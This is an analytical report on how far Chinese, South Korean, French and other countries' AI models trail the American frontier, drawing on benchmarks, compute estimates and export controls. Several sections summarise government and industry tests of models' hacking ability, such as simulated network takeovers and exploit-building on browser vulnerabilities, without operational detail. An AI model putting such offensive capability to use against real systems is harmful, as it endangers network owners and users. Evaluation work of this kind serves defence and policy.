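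AISI also found that open-weight models did the same work much more cheaply. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Attackers who use open-weight models therefore get an ability some months late, but can afford to use it far more often.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the jump of April 2026

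When AISI gave its figure, it warned that GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February 2026, which did not show that Chinese developers could soon match April's models. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest increases in hacking ability that the institute had ever observed. Epoch AI found a similar jump when it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test building exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability). On the resulting index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

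*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government institutes, was published a week after the Chinese model's release. On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released five weeks after GLM-5.2, could thus sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network without help.

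The joint test also included ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and awards marks for each stage of turning them into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The best American models reached the last and most serious stage, running the attacker's own code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 never reached it. UK AISI and CAISI did not give the lag in months, and their score for Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on this one benchmark and has a wide margin of error. The results nevertheless show that Kimi K3 had not ended the American lead in hacking, whatever its place in the general rankings.

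The evidence on GLM-5.3, from August, is more mixed. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, only those two models scored higher. In September, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic is a competitor with no reason to flatter Z.ai but some reason to stress the threat from China. The same article reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, had put GLM-5.3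 about four months behind the leading American systems.

Epoch AI's estimate was longer. In October 2026 it found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August. A four-month gap would put it level with the frontier in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived, and a gap of six to seven months with the frontier in January or February, around the time of Opus 4.6. The two estimates differ by only two or three months, but the largest recent jump in hacking ability came in those months, so the disagreement is about whether GLM-5.3 has made up any of that jump.

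Tests of longer attacks favour the more distant date. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 scenarios, each requiring an attacker to complete several dependent steps. The model completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that a closed model completed all twelve in another. The scenarios were not identical, and GPT-6 Astra is newer than the models of April, so these results can't be converted into a gap in months. They are consistent with AISI's findings on GLM-5.2 and the joint test's findings on Kimi K3. Chinese models come close on short, well-defined tasks and fall well behind on sustained attacks.

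Irregular also found a reason to be cautious about the short-task results. In tests of finding vulnerabilities in open-source code, GLM-5.3's reconstruction of code from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the firm examined. The model may have remembered some of these vulnerabilities from training rather than discovered them. That would be less useful to real attackers, who also need vulnerabilities that nobody has published.

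However, a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had attacked six releases of the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned these fixes into working exploits that cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim.

The table lists the estimates in months, ordered by date. Where an entry names a model, the lag is how far that model is behind the American frontier.

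| Date | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI, general index, Chinese models | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| January to September 2025 | AISI, cyber, open-weight models | 6 to 10 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI, general index, open-weight models | 4 on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI, overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| June 2026 | CAISI, overall, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
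| June 2026 | CAISI, cyber, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| June 2026 | AISI, cyber, GLM-5.2 | 4 (short tasks) to 7 (networks) |
| September 2026 | CAISI, cyber, GLM-5.3, as reported by The Straits Times | about 4 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI, cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

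## Why do estimates of the same gap disagree?

In the spring of 2026, Stanford HAI wrote that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed, while CAISI put it at about eight months. The estimates disagree partly because they use different units. Stanford reported a small percentage, which amounts to about five months of American progress. The rest of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, how hard they are, which models outsiders can test and who does the testing.

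### One model, two months behind or eight

Published estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed when it came out in April 2026 range from two to eight months. CAISI attributes the two-month estimate to DeepSeek, but it is CAISI's own reading of the scores in DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The report's text puts the model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, and DeepSeek's internal test of agent work placed it close to Opus 4.5, which was then five months old. ChinaTalk wrote in *DeepSeek V4* that the model felt further behind than that. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a much shorter lag. It pairs each open-weight model with the earliest closed model that has the same score on Artificial Analysis's index, which for V4 is Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

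| Source | Basis | V4's lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, reading DeepSeek's scores | Tests that DeepSeek reported | about 2 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek's own judgement, reasoning only | 3 to 6 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | Attacks on a simulated network | more than 7 |
| CAISI | Its own choice of tests in five domains | about 8 |

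CAISI's results show how the choice of tests can produce either answer. CAISI ran V4 on the same nine benchmarks as Opus 4.6, one of the two models that V4 seemed to match on DeepSeek's figures. V4 scored higher on the three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and research-level science problems. It was 14 points behind on the hacking challenges, 16 on the programming test PortBench and 17 on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's report includes none of these three tests. DeepSeek couldn't have included PortBench, because CAISI keeps it secret. Anyone who relies on a developer's report sees only the tests that the developer was able to run and chose to publish.

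### Public and private tests

In May 2026 the maintainers of the benchmark WeirdML compared the gap between open-weight and closed models on public benchmarks with the gap on private ones. Developers can train for public benchmarks, sometimes by accident. The comparison used eight private and nine public benchmarks, with score thresholds on each, usually every five percentage points. For each threshold, the researchers measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. They excluded a crossing if a model without a score would probably have crossed the threshold first and changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the researchers overruled it in several cases, always to include a crossing. About 110 crossings remained.

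Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference from mid-2024 onwards. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 reached levels that OpenAI's o1-preview had set 4.3 months earlier, and it has since grown on both kinds of test.

The estimate from private benchmarks may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise to store no data, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and some of the ARC-AGI questions have passed through closed developers' servers, which could have raised American scores on both. The first model to cross a threshold has often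 had a lucky run, and testers usually run more closed models, which gives the closed side more chances of one. Finally, all three benchmarks in the study's reasoning category are private, so Chinese models may have done worse on private tests partly because those tests demand more reasoning. The researchers, however, suspected that the gap on real work was even larger, though they called this speculation.

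Bad hosting cannot explain CAISI's estimate that V4 is eight months behind, because CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' parameters and ran them on its own cloud servers. Secret questions can't explain all of the gap either, because V4 solved fewer than half as many of the hacking challenges as GPT-5.5 did, and CAISI's July report lists those challenges as public.

The WeirdML team's finding that the gap has grown since early 2025 is also disputed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. They chose different benchmarks for each era and timed how long an open-weight model took to match the average score of the era's first closed leader. Matching o1-preview took 8.5 months, and matching Opus 4.5 took 4.8. However, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests and stayed ahead of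 open-weight models for six months, which is well over half the time it took to match o1-preview.

The two studies disagree even about the lag behind a single American model, o1-preview. The WeirdML team counted each threshold separately, so R1 began to close the gap as soon as it was released. Cloutier and colleagues counted the gap as closed only when the average score caught up. R1 was 12 points short on that measure, and an updated version did not catch up until May 2025. Both methods are reasonable, but the second gives twice the lag of the first.

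### Tests that are too easy

In CAISI's July results, the gap almost disappeared on the easiest, or saturated, tests. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both averaged about 96 per cent, half a point apart, across the three mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the other five benchmarks, GLM-5.2 averaged 50 per cent and Mythos Preview 75. The gap in the same report is therefore half a point or 25 points, depending on which tests are used. Saturation also distorts estimates of how far one model lags behind another in time. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 equal overall to a much older model than Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, so that test alone would show no lag.

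Votes from users have a similar weakness. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the Chinese model had "all but erased" the American lead. Kimi K3 had just passed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena's user-voted ratings for front-end code, the code behind the part of a website that visitors see. Days later, CAISI and its British counterpart published the hacking tests in which Kimi K3 never achieved a complete exploit. Cloutier and colleagues also ranked Kimi K3 above Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but wrote that they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

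### When the index changes

Index publishers have to replace saturated tests from time to time, and doing so can change the measured gap. Artificial Analysis made its Intelligence Index harder in January 2026, and the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put GPT-5.5 six points ahead of Kimi K2.6 and eight ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index again, which widened GPT-5.5's lead to 12 points over Kimi and 11 over DeepSeek and reversed the order of the two Chinese models.

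The gap widened again between August and September, from three points to nine. Changes to the index caused two-thirds of the increase, and this time new American models caused the other third. In August, GLM-5.3 had 60 points and the leader, Claude Opus 5, had 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated, added harder office tasks and doubled the weight of private tests to 40 per cent. A further revision raised that weight to 45 per cent, and on this version Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5 at 51 and GLM-5.3 at 44. The index changes alone had widened the gap between these two models to seven points. Two newer American models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53, which brought China's deficit to nine points.

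The revised index probably gives a better picture, since it relies less on easy tests and on questions that developers can train for. But the gap in ability did not triple in a month. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index again. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and includes several tests missing from the summer's versions. A gap on version 5 is therefore not comparable with August's three-point gap either.

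### Models that outsiders cannot test

OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months to release a finished model, while Z.ai probably takes days, according to the Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3*. The article says the two American companies very likely have far better internal models than Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's parameters for about two weeks of safety checks, but paying subscribers could use the model from the first day.

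If analysts counted lags from the day each developer finished its model instead of the day it released it, the lag would grow by the leader's delay between those dates, minus the follower's. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. GPT-4's 14-month lead over Chinese models on Epoch AI's index would therefore become about 21 months, minus the Chinese developer's own delay, which is unknown.

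In a more recent example, Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. They argue that such delays are not new and so cannot explain why Chinese and other open-weight models now catch up sooner. But by their two figures, the American delay has fallen by more than three months. If so, the lag between finished models has shrunk faster than the lag between public releases. This is weak evidence of a trend because it comes from only two models, and one of the dates is a guess.

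CAISI's July tests provide rare evidence of how much a restricted model can widen the gap, because they included Mythos Preview, which was not on general release. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5 and 36 behind Mythos Preview, so counting the restricted model almost doubled the gap.

No comparable test covers the models that Chinese companies have kept internal. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese laboratories have recently been moving away from open release, which would make foreign testers more dependent on the developers for access. None of these estimates include any models that either government has built for itself.

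### Who does the measuring

Critics have asked whether CAISI can be neutral. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also administers the limits on chip sales to China. When CAISI published its results for Kimi K3, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented them as evidence of American leadership. In *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter noted that two of the tests with the widest gaps came from CAISI. The commenter thought DeepSeek had more likely tuned V4 for public tests, but offered a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests only the American government can run. The commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

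The objection is fair for PortBench, which nobody outside CAISI can check, but weaker for the other tests. CAISI now describes the hacking challenges as public, and ARC-AGI-2, where V4 was furthest behind Opus 4.6, belongs to the independent ARC Prize Foundation. On its own hacking tasks, AISI also found V4 five to more than seven months behind, although Britain is an American ally and hacking is only one ability. Keeping a test secret stops developers from training for it, but it also means that others have to trust whoever keeps the test. A Chinese institute could settle the matter by running PortBench itself, but CAISI would have to hand over the questions, which would then no longer be secret from China.

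Even an honest tester can put one side at a disadvantage through the test set-up. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

Developers benefit from high benchmark scores. Z.ai is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and according to Interconnects its public benchmark scores directly affect its share price. Interconnects also reports that many companies, including American ones, buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on, so inflated scores are not limited to China. Inflation distorts the measured gap only if one side inflates more, and the difference between private and public test results suggests that the open-weight developers do. DeepSeek's admission that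 V4 was three to six months behind is more credible than most such statements, because the company had an incentive to name a smaller number.

### A defensible range

Training for public tests, saturated benchmarks and American release delays all make the gap look smaller than it is. Poor hosting, set-ups that suit American models, lucky first crossings and any leak of private questions to American developers make it look larger. The first group seems to matter more. CAISI ruled out poor hosting and still estimated the gap at eight months, and AISI describes its own underestimate as slight, whereas a change of index alone more than doubled the measured gap between Opus 5 and GLM-5.3.

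A lag of five to nine months is a defensible estimate for the overall ability of released models in the first half of 2026. Estimates of two or three months rely on tests chosen by developers or on versions of an index that its publisher has since replaced. The ten-month estimate at the top of the range from private tests may be partly due to hosting that lowered the lagging models' scores.

The lag between finished models is probably two to four months longer. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, selected customers got it about two months later and the public got Fable 5 almost four months later. That would put the gap at seven to 13 months, but only if Chinese developers hold almost nothing back, which no outsider has been able to check.

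## How far behind are other countries?

In late 2025 only seven countries had a model among the world's 200 best, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, a survey of where people build and use AI. Microsoft compared the best model from each country with OpenAI's GPT-5, which led at the time. China's trailed by 5.3 months, South Korea's by 5.9, France's by 7.0, Britain's by 7.7, Canada's by 7.8 and Israel's by 11.6, as Waters (2026) reported in *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist*.

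Each of these lags is based on one model. China's comes from DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus and Israel's from AI21 Labs' Jamba Large 1.7, according to CTech's *Israel among global AI leaders, Microsoft report*. Microsoft's summary gives no formula for converting scores into months, so the best check is to compare its lags with other indexes. The lags are also a year old, and the May 2026 edition, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), has newer figures on AI use but does not update them.

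### France and South Korea on other indexes

France is much further behind than seven months. Mistral Medium 3.5, released by the Paris company Mistral AI in late April 2026, scores 142.5 on Epoch AI's index. Under the look-back rule that Epoch uses for China, American models were last at that level at the end of March 2025, so France is 13 months behind. Without the rule's one-point tolerance, the comparison is with OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and the lag is 16 months. Even if the model's score were at the top of its 90 per cent interval, France would be a year behind.

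By the same rule, Mistral Large 2 was a little over two months behind in July 2024 and Mistral Medium 3 was almost eight months behind in May 2025, so Microsoft's figure fits the middle of a long period in which Mistral fell further behind. Epoch may not have scored every Mistral model, and including a missing one could make the latest lag somewhat shorter.

Epoch's September list has no models from South Korea, Japan, India, Canada or Israel. The latest model from the United Arab Emirates is a small Falcon model from May 2024. Its larger predecessor, Falcon-180B, scored 14 points below GPT-4 in September 2023. Epoch leaves out models with too few test scores, so a country's absence may only mean that few people have tested its models.

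South Korea appears on Artificial Analysis's index, and *AAII* (Kim, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the firm called the country a clear third behind the United States and China. Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47, and Solar Pro 4, from the start-up Upstage, scored 42. These were the two highest scores outside the leading two countries, so the best French, Japanese, Indian and Emirati models scored 42 at most.

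Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet that South Korea was now one of the top three AI powers, according to Money Today (2026). But the ranking doesn't show how far apart the three countries were. That month China was three points behind the United States, and South Korea was 13 points behind China.

Combining the two indexes gives a rough estimate of South Korea's lag. On Artificial Analysis's index, South Korea's Motif 3, released in July 2026, is comfortably ahead of Inkling, an American open-weight model. Inkling scores 148.7 on Epoch AI's index, a level the frontier passed with GPT-5 in August 2025. If Epoch's index ranked the two models in the same order, Motif 3 would be at most about 11 months behind. The lag is certainly longer than China's, and Microsoft's estimate of 5.9 months now looks too short.

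### Which country does a model belong to?

Britain's estimated lag depends almost entirely on whether Google DeepMind's models count as British. The laboratory has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company and trains its models on that company's chips. Epoch AI lists all of Google DeepMind's models as American. Microsoft evidently counts at least some as British, since its estimate that Britain is 7.7 months behind seems to be based on Gemma, Google DeepMind's family of open-weight models.

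If all of Google DeepMind's models counted as British, Britain would have ranked first in the world for three weeks, because Gemini 3 Pro topped Epoch AI's index from 18 November to 11 December 2025. The laboratory has since fallen behind again, and its best model on the September list, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was about five months behind the frontier when it came out in August 2026. Without Google DeepMind, Britain would have almost no models to measure. The latest on Epoch's list from another British company is Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2, from July 2023. Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* (2026) assigns models by where the developer is based, but then merges Britain, France and Germany into a single "Europe", which hides how much Britain's position depends on Google DeepMind.

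Britain has authority over the laboratory's staff and offices in London, and the United States has authority over its owner. Either government could probably make the laboratory stop work, which is what matters for a safety agreement. An agreement that both had signed would therefore not need to settle whether the laboratory counts as British or American.

### South Korea's tournament

South Korea has the most closely documented attempt by another country to build its own models. In June 2025 its government announced a project to develop a "sovereign" model, meaning one that Korean organisations could train, change and run without depending on a foreign laboratory. It set up a tournament instead of picking one company, as Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) describe in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*. Fifteen groups applied and the government selected five: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research,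 SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. About every six months it would eliminate the weakest and give its resources to the others, until two winners remained at the end of 2026.

The total budget is about $350 million, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI or Anthropic has raised. For the first round, the government rented computing power from SK Telecom and Naver, equal to about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and shared it among the other three teams. It spent roughly $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts from Korean companies. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

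Benchmarks counted for 40 per cent of the marks, expert review for 35 and user testing for 25. NC AI came last in the first round, and the government also disqualified Naver because its model used components from Alibaba's Qwen models to process images and sound. Naver said it had its own versions and could swap them in at any time. Officials had not made clear beforehand how much foreign material they would allow. They later ruled that teams could copy a foreign design but had to train every component themselves.

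Motif Technologies joined as a replacement. It has fewer than 30 employees, has raised $17 million and uses 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Kan and colleagues estimate that the compute for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million, and they call the model the best open-weight model from outside China. The government eliminated Motif in August 2026. The company had come first on benchmarks but last with both the experts and the users. The users knew whose model they were testing, which may have favoured the famous companies, and the experts scored criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact". Kan and colleagues find the decision baffling, though they concede that Motif may have trained its model to do well on benchmarks.

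The tournament produced a good model cheaply, but the company that made it then lost its support from the tournament. According to Kim, Bae told the cabinet a week after the result that the tournament had been a response to a chip shortage and could not continue in its present form. The Korean models have 300 to 750 billion parameters, while the largest American ones have several trillion. Bae promised more chips and data in 2027 for an attempt to build a frontier model.

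South Korea could scale up its own models much further if it used some of the data centres that SK Group, GS Group and Naver plan to build. In July the country announced $919 billion of investment in these centres, which are expected to draw 8.4 gigawatts by 2029 and 18.4 by 2035. Motif's chips draw less than two megawatts, so the first stage alone would draw more than 4,000 times as much power. But Kan and colleagues expect much of this capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI. South Korea also has no domestic chip that can compete with Nvidia's, so even a model trained there without foreign laboratories would depend on an American supplier.

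### Having a frontier model and having access to one

A country without a frontier model can use another country's, and most do. Microsoft estimates that 70.1 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3 per cent in the United States. The share of people using AI in Japan grew by about a third in less than a year, which Microsoft attributes partly to foreign models' improved Japanese. On one knowledge test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English.

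The US government has shown that it can take such access away. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce issued an export order that applied to any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a result (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Cyber Security News (2026) traces the order to Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers, who worried that users could get round the models' safeguards.

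Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 first, for a group of American organisations, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

Foreign users lost little general capability under the order, because it did not cover GPT-5.5 Pro, which was within a point of Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. Foreign defenders of computer networks probably lost more, since CAISI had found the earlier Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploiting vulnerabilities. A wider cut-off would have been far more serious. The table shows the best general model that a country could have used at the end of June under different restrictions, with lags calculated by Epoch's look-back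 rule.

| Models still available | Best of them | ECI score | Months behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All released models | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| All except Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0 |
| No American models | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | about 7 |
| Open-weight models only | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | about 7 |
| French models only | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 15 |

For most countries, then, Chinese open-weight models are better insurance than a national programme, at least for now. Kan and colleagues point out the limits of this insurance. Moonshot already requires companies that earn more than $20 million a year from hosting models to negotiate a separate agreement before offering Kimi K3. A laboratory that publishes its parameters today may stop doing so, and a copy that a country has already downloaded falls further behind newer models every month.

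### What "multilateral" would mean

An agreement that restricted only models beyond today's frontier would at first bind companies in two countries, the United States and China. At their present pace, France and South Korea would reach the limit perhaps a year later, and most other countries later still or never. But if a small company like Motif can get within a year of the frontier for $15 million, a sum dozens of governments could afford, an agreement between the United States and China alone would soon need more signatories.

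A government in Paris or Seoul has more reason to care how far its own models are from the frontier, and whether it will be allowed to use American ones, than whether China is five or nine months behind the United States. Many governments do not aim for the frontier. India, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore, for example, want domestic AI mainly to improve public services, according to Chatham House. An offer of dependable access might persuade such states to sign a safety agreement, but after June 2026 they would have good reason to ask for the offer in writing.

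Other states would matter to an agreement as hosts of data centres. The United States has 53.7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and China has 31.9, together about 86 per cent of the world's total, according to figures Waters reports. That leaves roughly 14 gigawatts in all other countries. South Korea's plan for 2029 would alone increase this remaining capacity by 60 per cent, and inspectors checking for forbidden training runs there would need South Korea's permission to enter.

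A third group supplies the equipment. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each part of the industry is by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and only three companies make in quantity, scores 4,174. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The Netherlands is not among the seven countries on Microsoft's list. Its influence over an agreement would come from its power to withhold those machines, however far behind its models were.

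## How much of the gap comes from access to chips?

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China. The government reasoned that a laboratory with fewer chips will build weaker models, or build them later. By most estimates, America has six to nine times as much compute as China. That difference in hardware alone would put China about two years behind, but its best models have trailed America's by an average of seven months.

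### What laboratories do with their chips

The most demanding job is pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of words of text. Thousands of chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange results, so they must be in a single cluster or in a few clusters with very fast links between them. A developer with fewer or slower chips has to accept a smaller model, less data or a longer wait. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days for a training run the size of Kimi K3's, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips could in theory finish it in five days.

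The final training run may account for a fifth or less of a project's compute. Before that run, researchers test designs and datasets on smaller models, and a laboratory that is short of chips can test fewer ideas. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the compute in this stage goes to generating the attempts. Separate copies of the model can generate them independently, so slow chips are less of a handicap than in pre-training, but fewer chips still mean fewer attempts.

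Chips also limit how many people can use the finished model. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of launching Kimi K3 because it was running short of chips to serve them, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. A country needs only one laboratory with one good cluster to come close to the frontier, so its best model can be months behind while the total amount of AI work it can do is years behind.

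### How much compute each country has

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that Chinese companies could use, including chips abroad.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
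| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign, bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If American companies could use all the chips that Chinese companies did not, they had about six times as much compute. A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated China's total from the compute that Chinese models would need for training and serving, and got nearly the same figure. Official Chinese figures are lower but of the same order of magnitude. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites 788 exaflops for June 2025, about 800,000 H100-equivalents. That figure covers only compute inside China and predates a lot of buying.

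Other ways of counting give larger ratios. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Five American companies owned more than 70 per cent, or about 14 times as much. But this measure leaves out rented and smuggled chips, and the only Chinese-made chips it includes are Huawei's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts compute by location. It puts 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 in America and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about seven, compared with Parrack's estimate of nine.

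ChinaTalk revised its model in November. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's compute, and at a third (1.2 million H100-equivalents) of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training. These figures imply that China can now use at least six million H100-equivalents in total, twice April's estimate, though some of the increase may come from the change in model. Days earlier, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* had put the rented share at two-fifths, so all of these numbers are rough.

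The largest individual sites are easier to check, because analysts can monitor them in satellite images. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's record of the largest sites over time shows that a Google data centre reached Horinger's present size in August 2024, two years before Horinger did.

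### How much each country adds in a year

The difference in new supply is larger than the difference in stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so in H100-equivalents the figures are 880,000 and 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent given the uncertainty in the estimates. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

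Memory is Huawei's most immediate problem. An AI chip can only work as fast as it receives data, so the best ones sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese manufacturers have only begun to make this memory in quantity. Before the US restricted sales of foreign memory in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind, which is adequate for reading a user's prompt but much less suited to writing the answer.

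Huawei's chips are also slow. The Ascend 950 does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 and a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Export controls keep Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from getting the most advanced chip-printing machines, so SMIC's best process fits only 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese company TSMC fits twice as many for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

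If Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects it to make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it would make 12 to 18 million in 2030, fewer than Nvidia will make in 2026. Comparing chips by arithmetic speed overstates the gap in serving users, because serving depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei Ascend chips in training, but three to five in serving users.

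### What the two countries have spent on training

Estimates of the compute used to train individual models are uncertain because most developers do not publish the figures. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI, except the one for Kimi K3, which is Cunningham's. Epoch labels its figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max as speculative. Cunningham had to assume that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as much text as another Chinese developer used, and he counted only pre-training.

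| Model | Released | Country | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | US | 21 | 125.8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | US | 500 | 147.4 |
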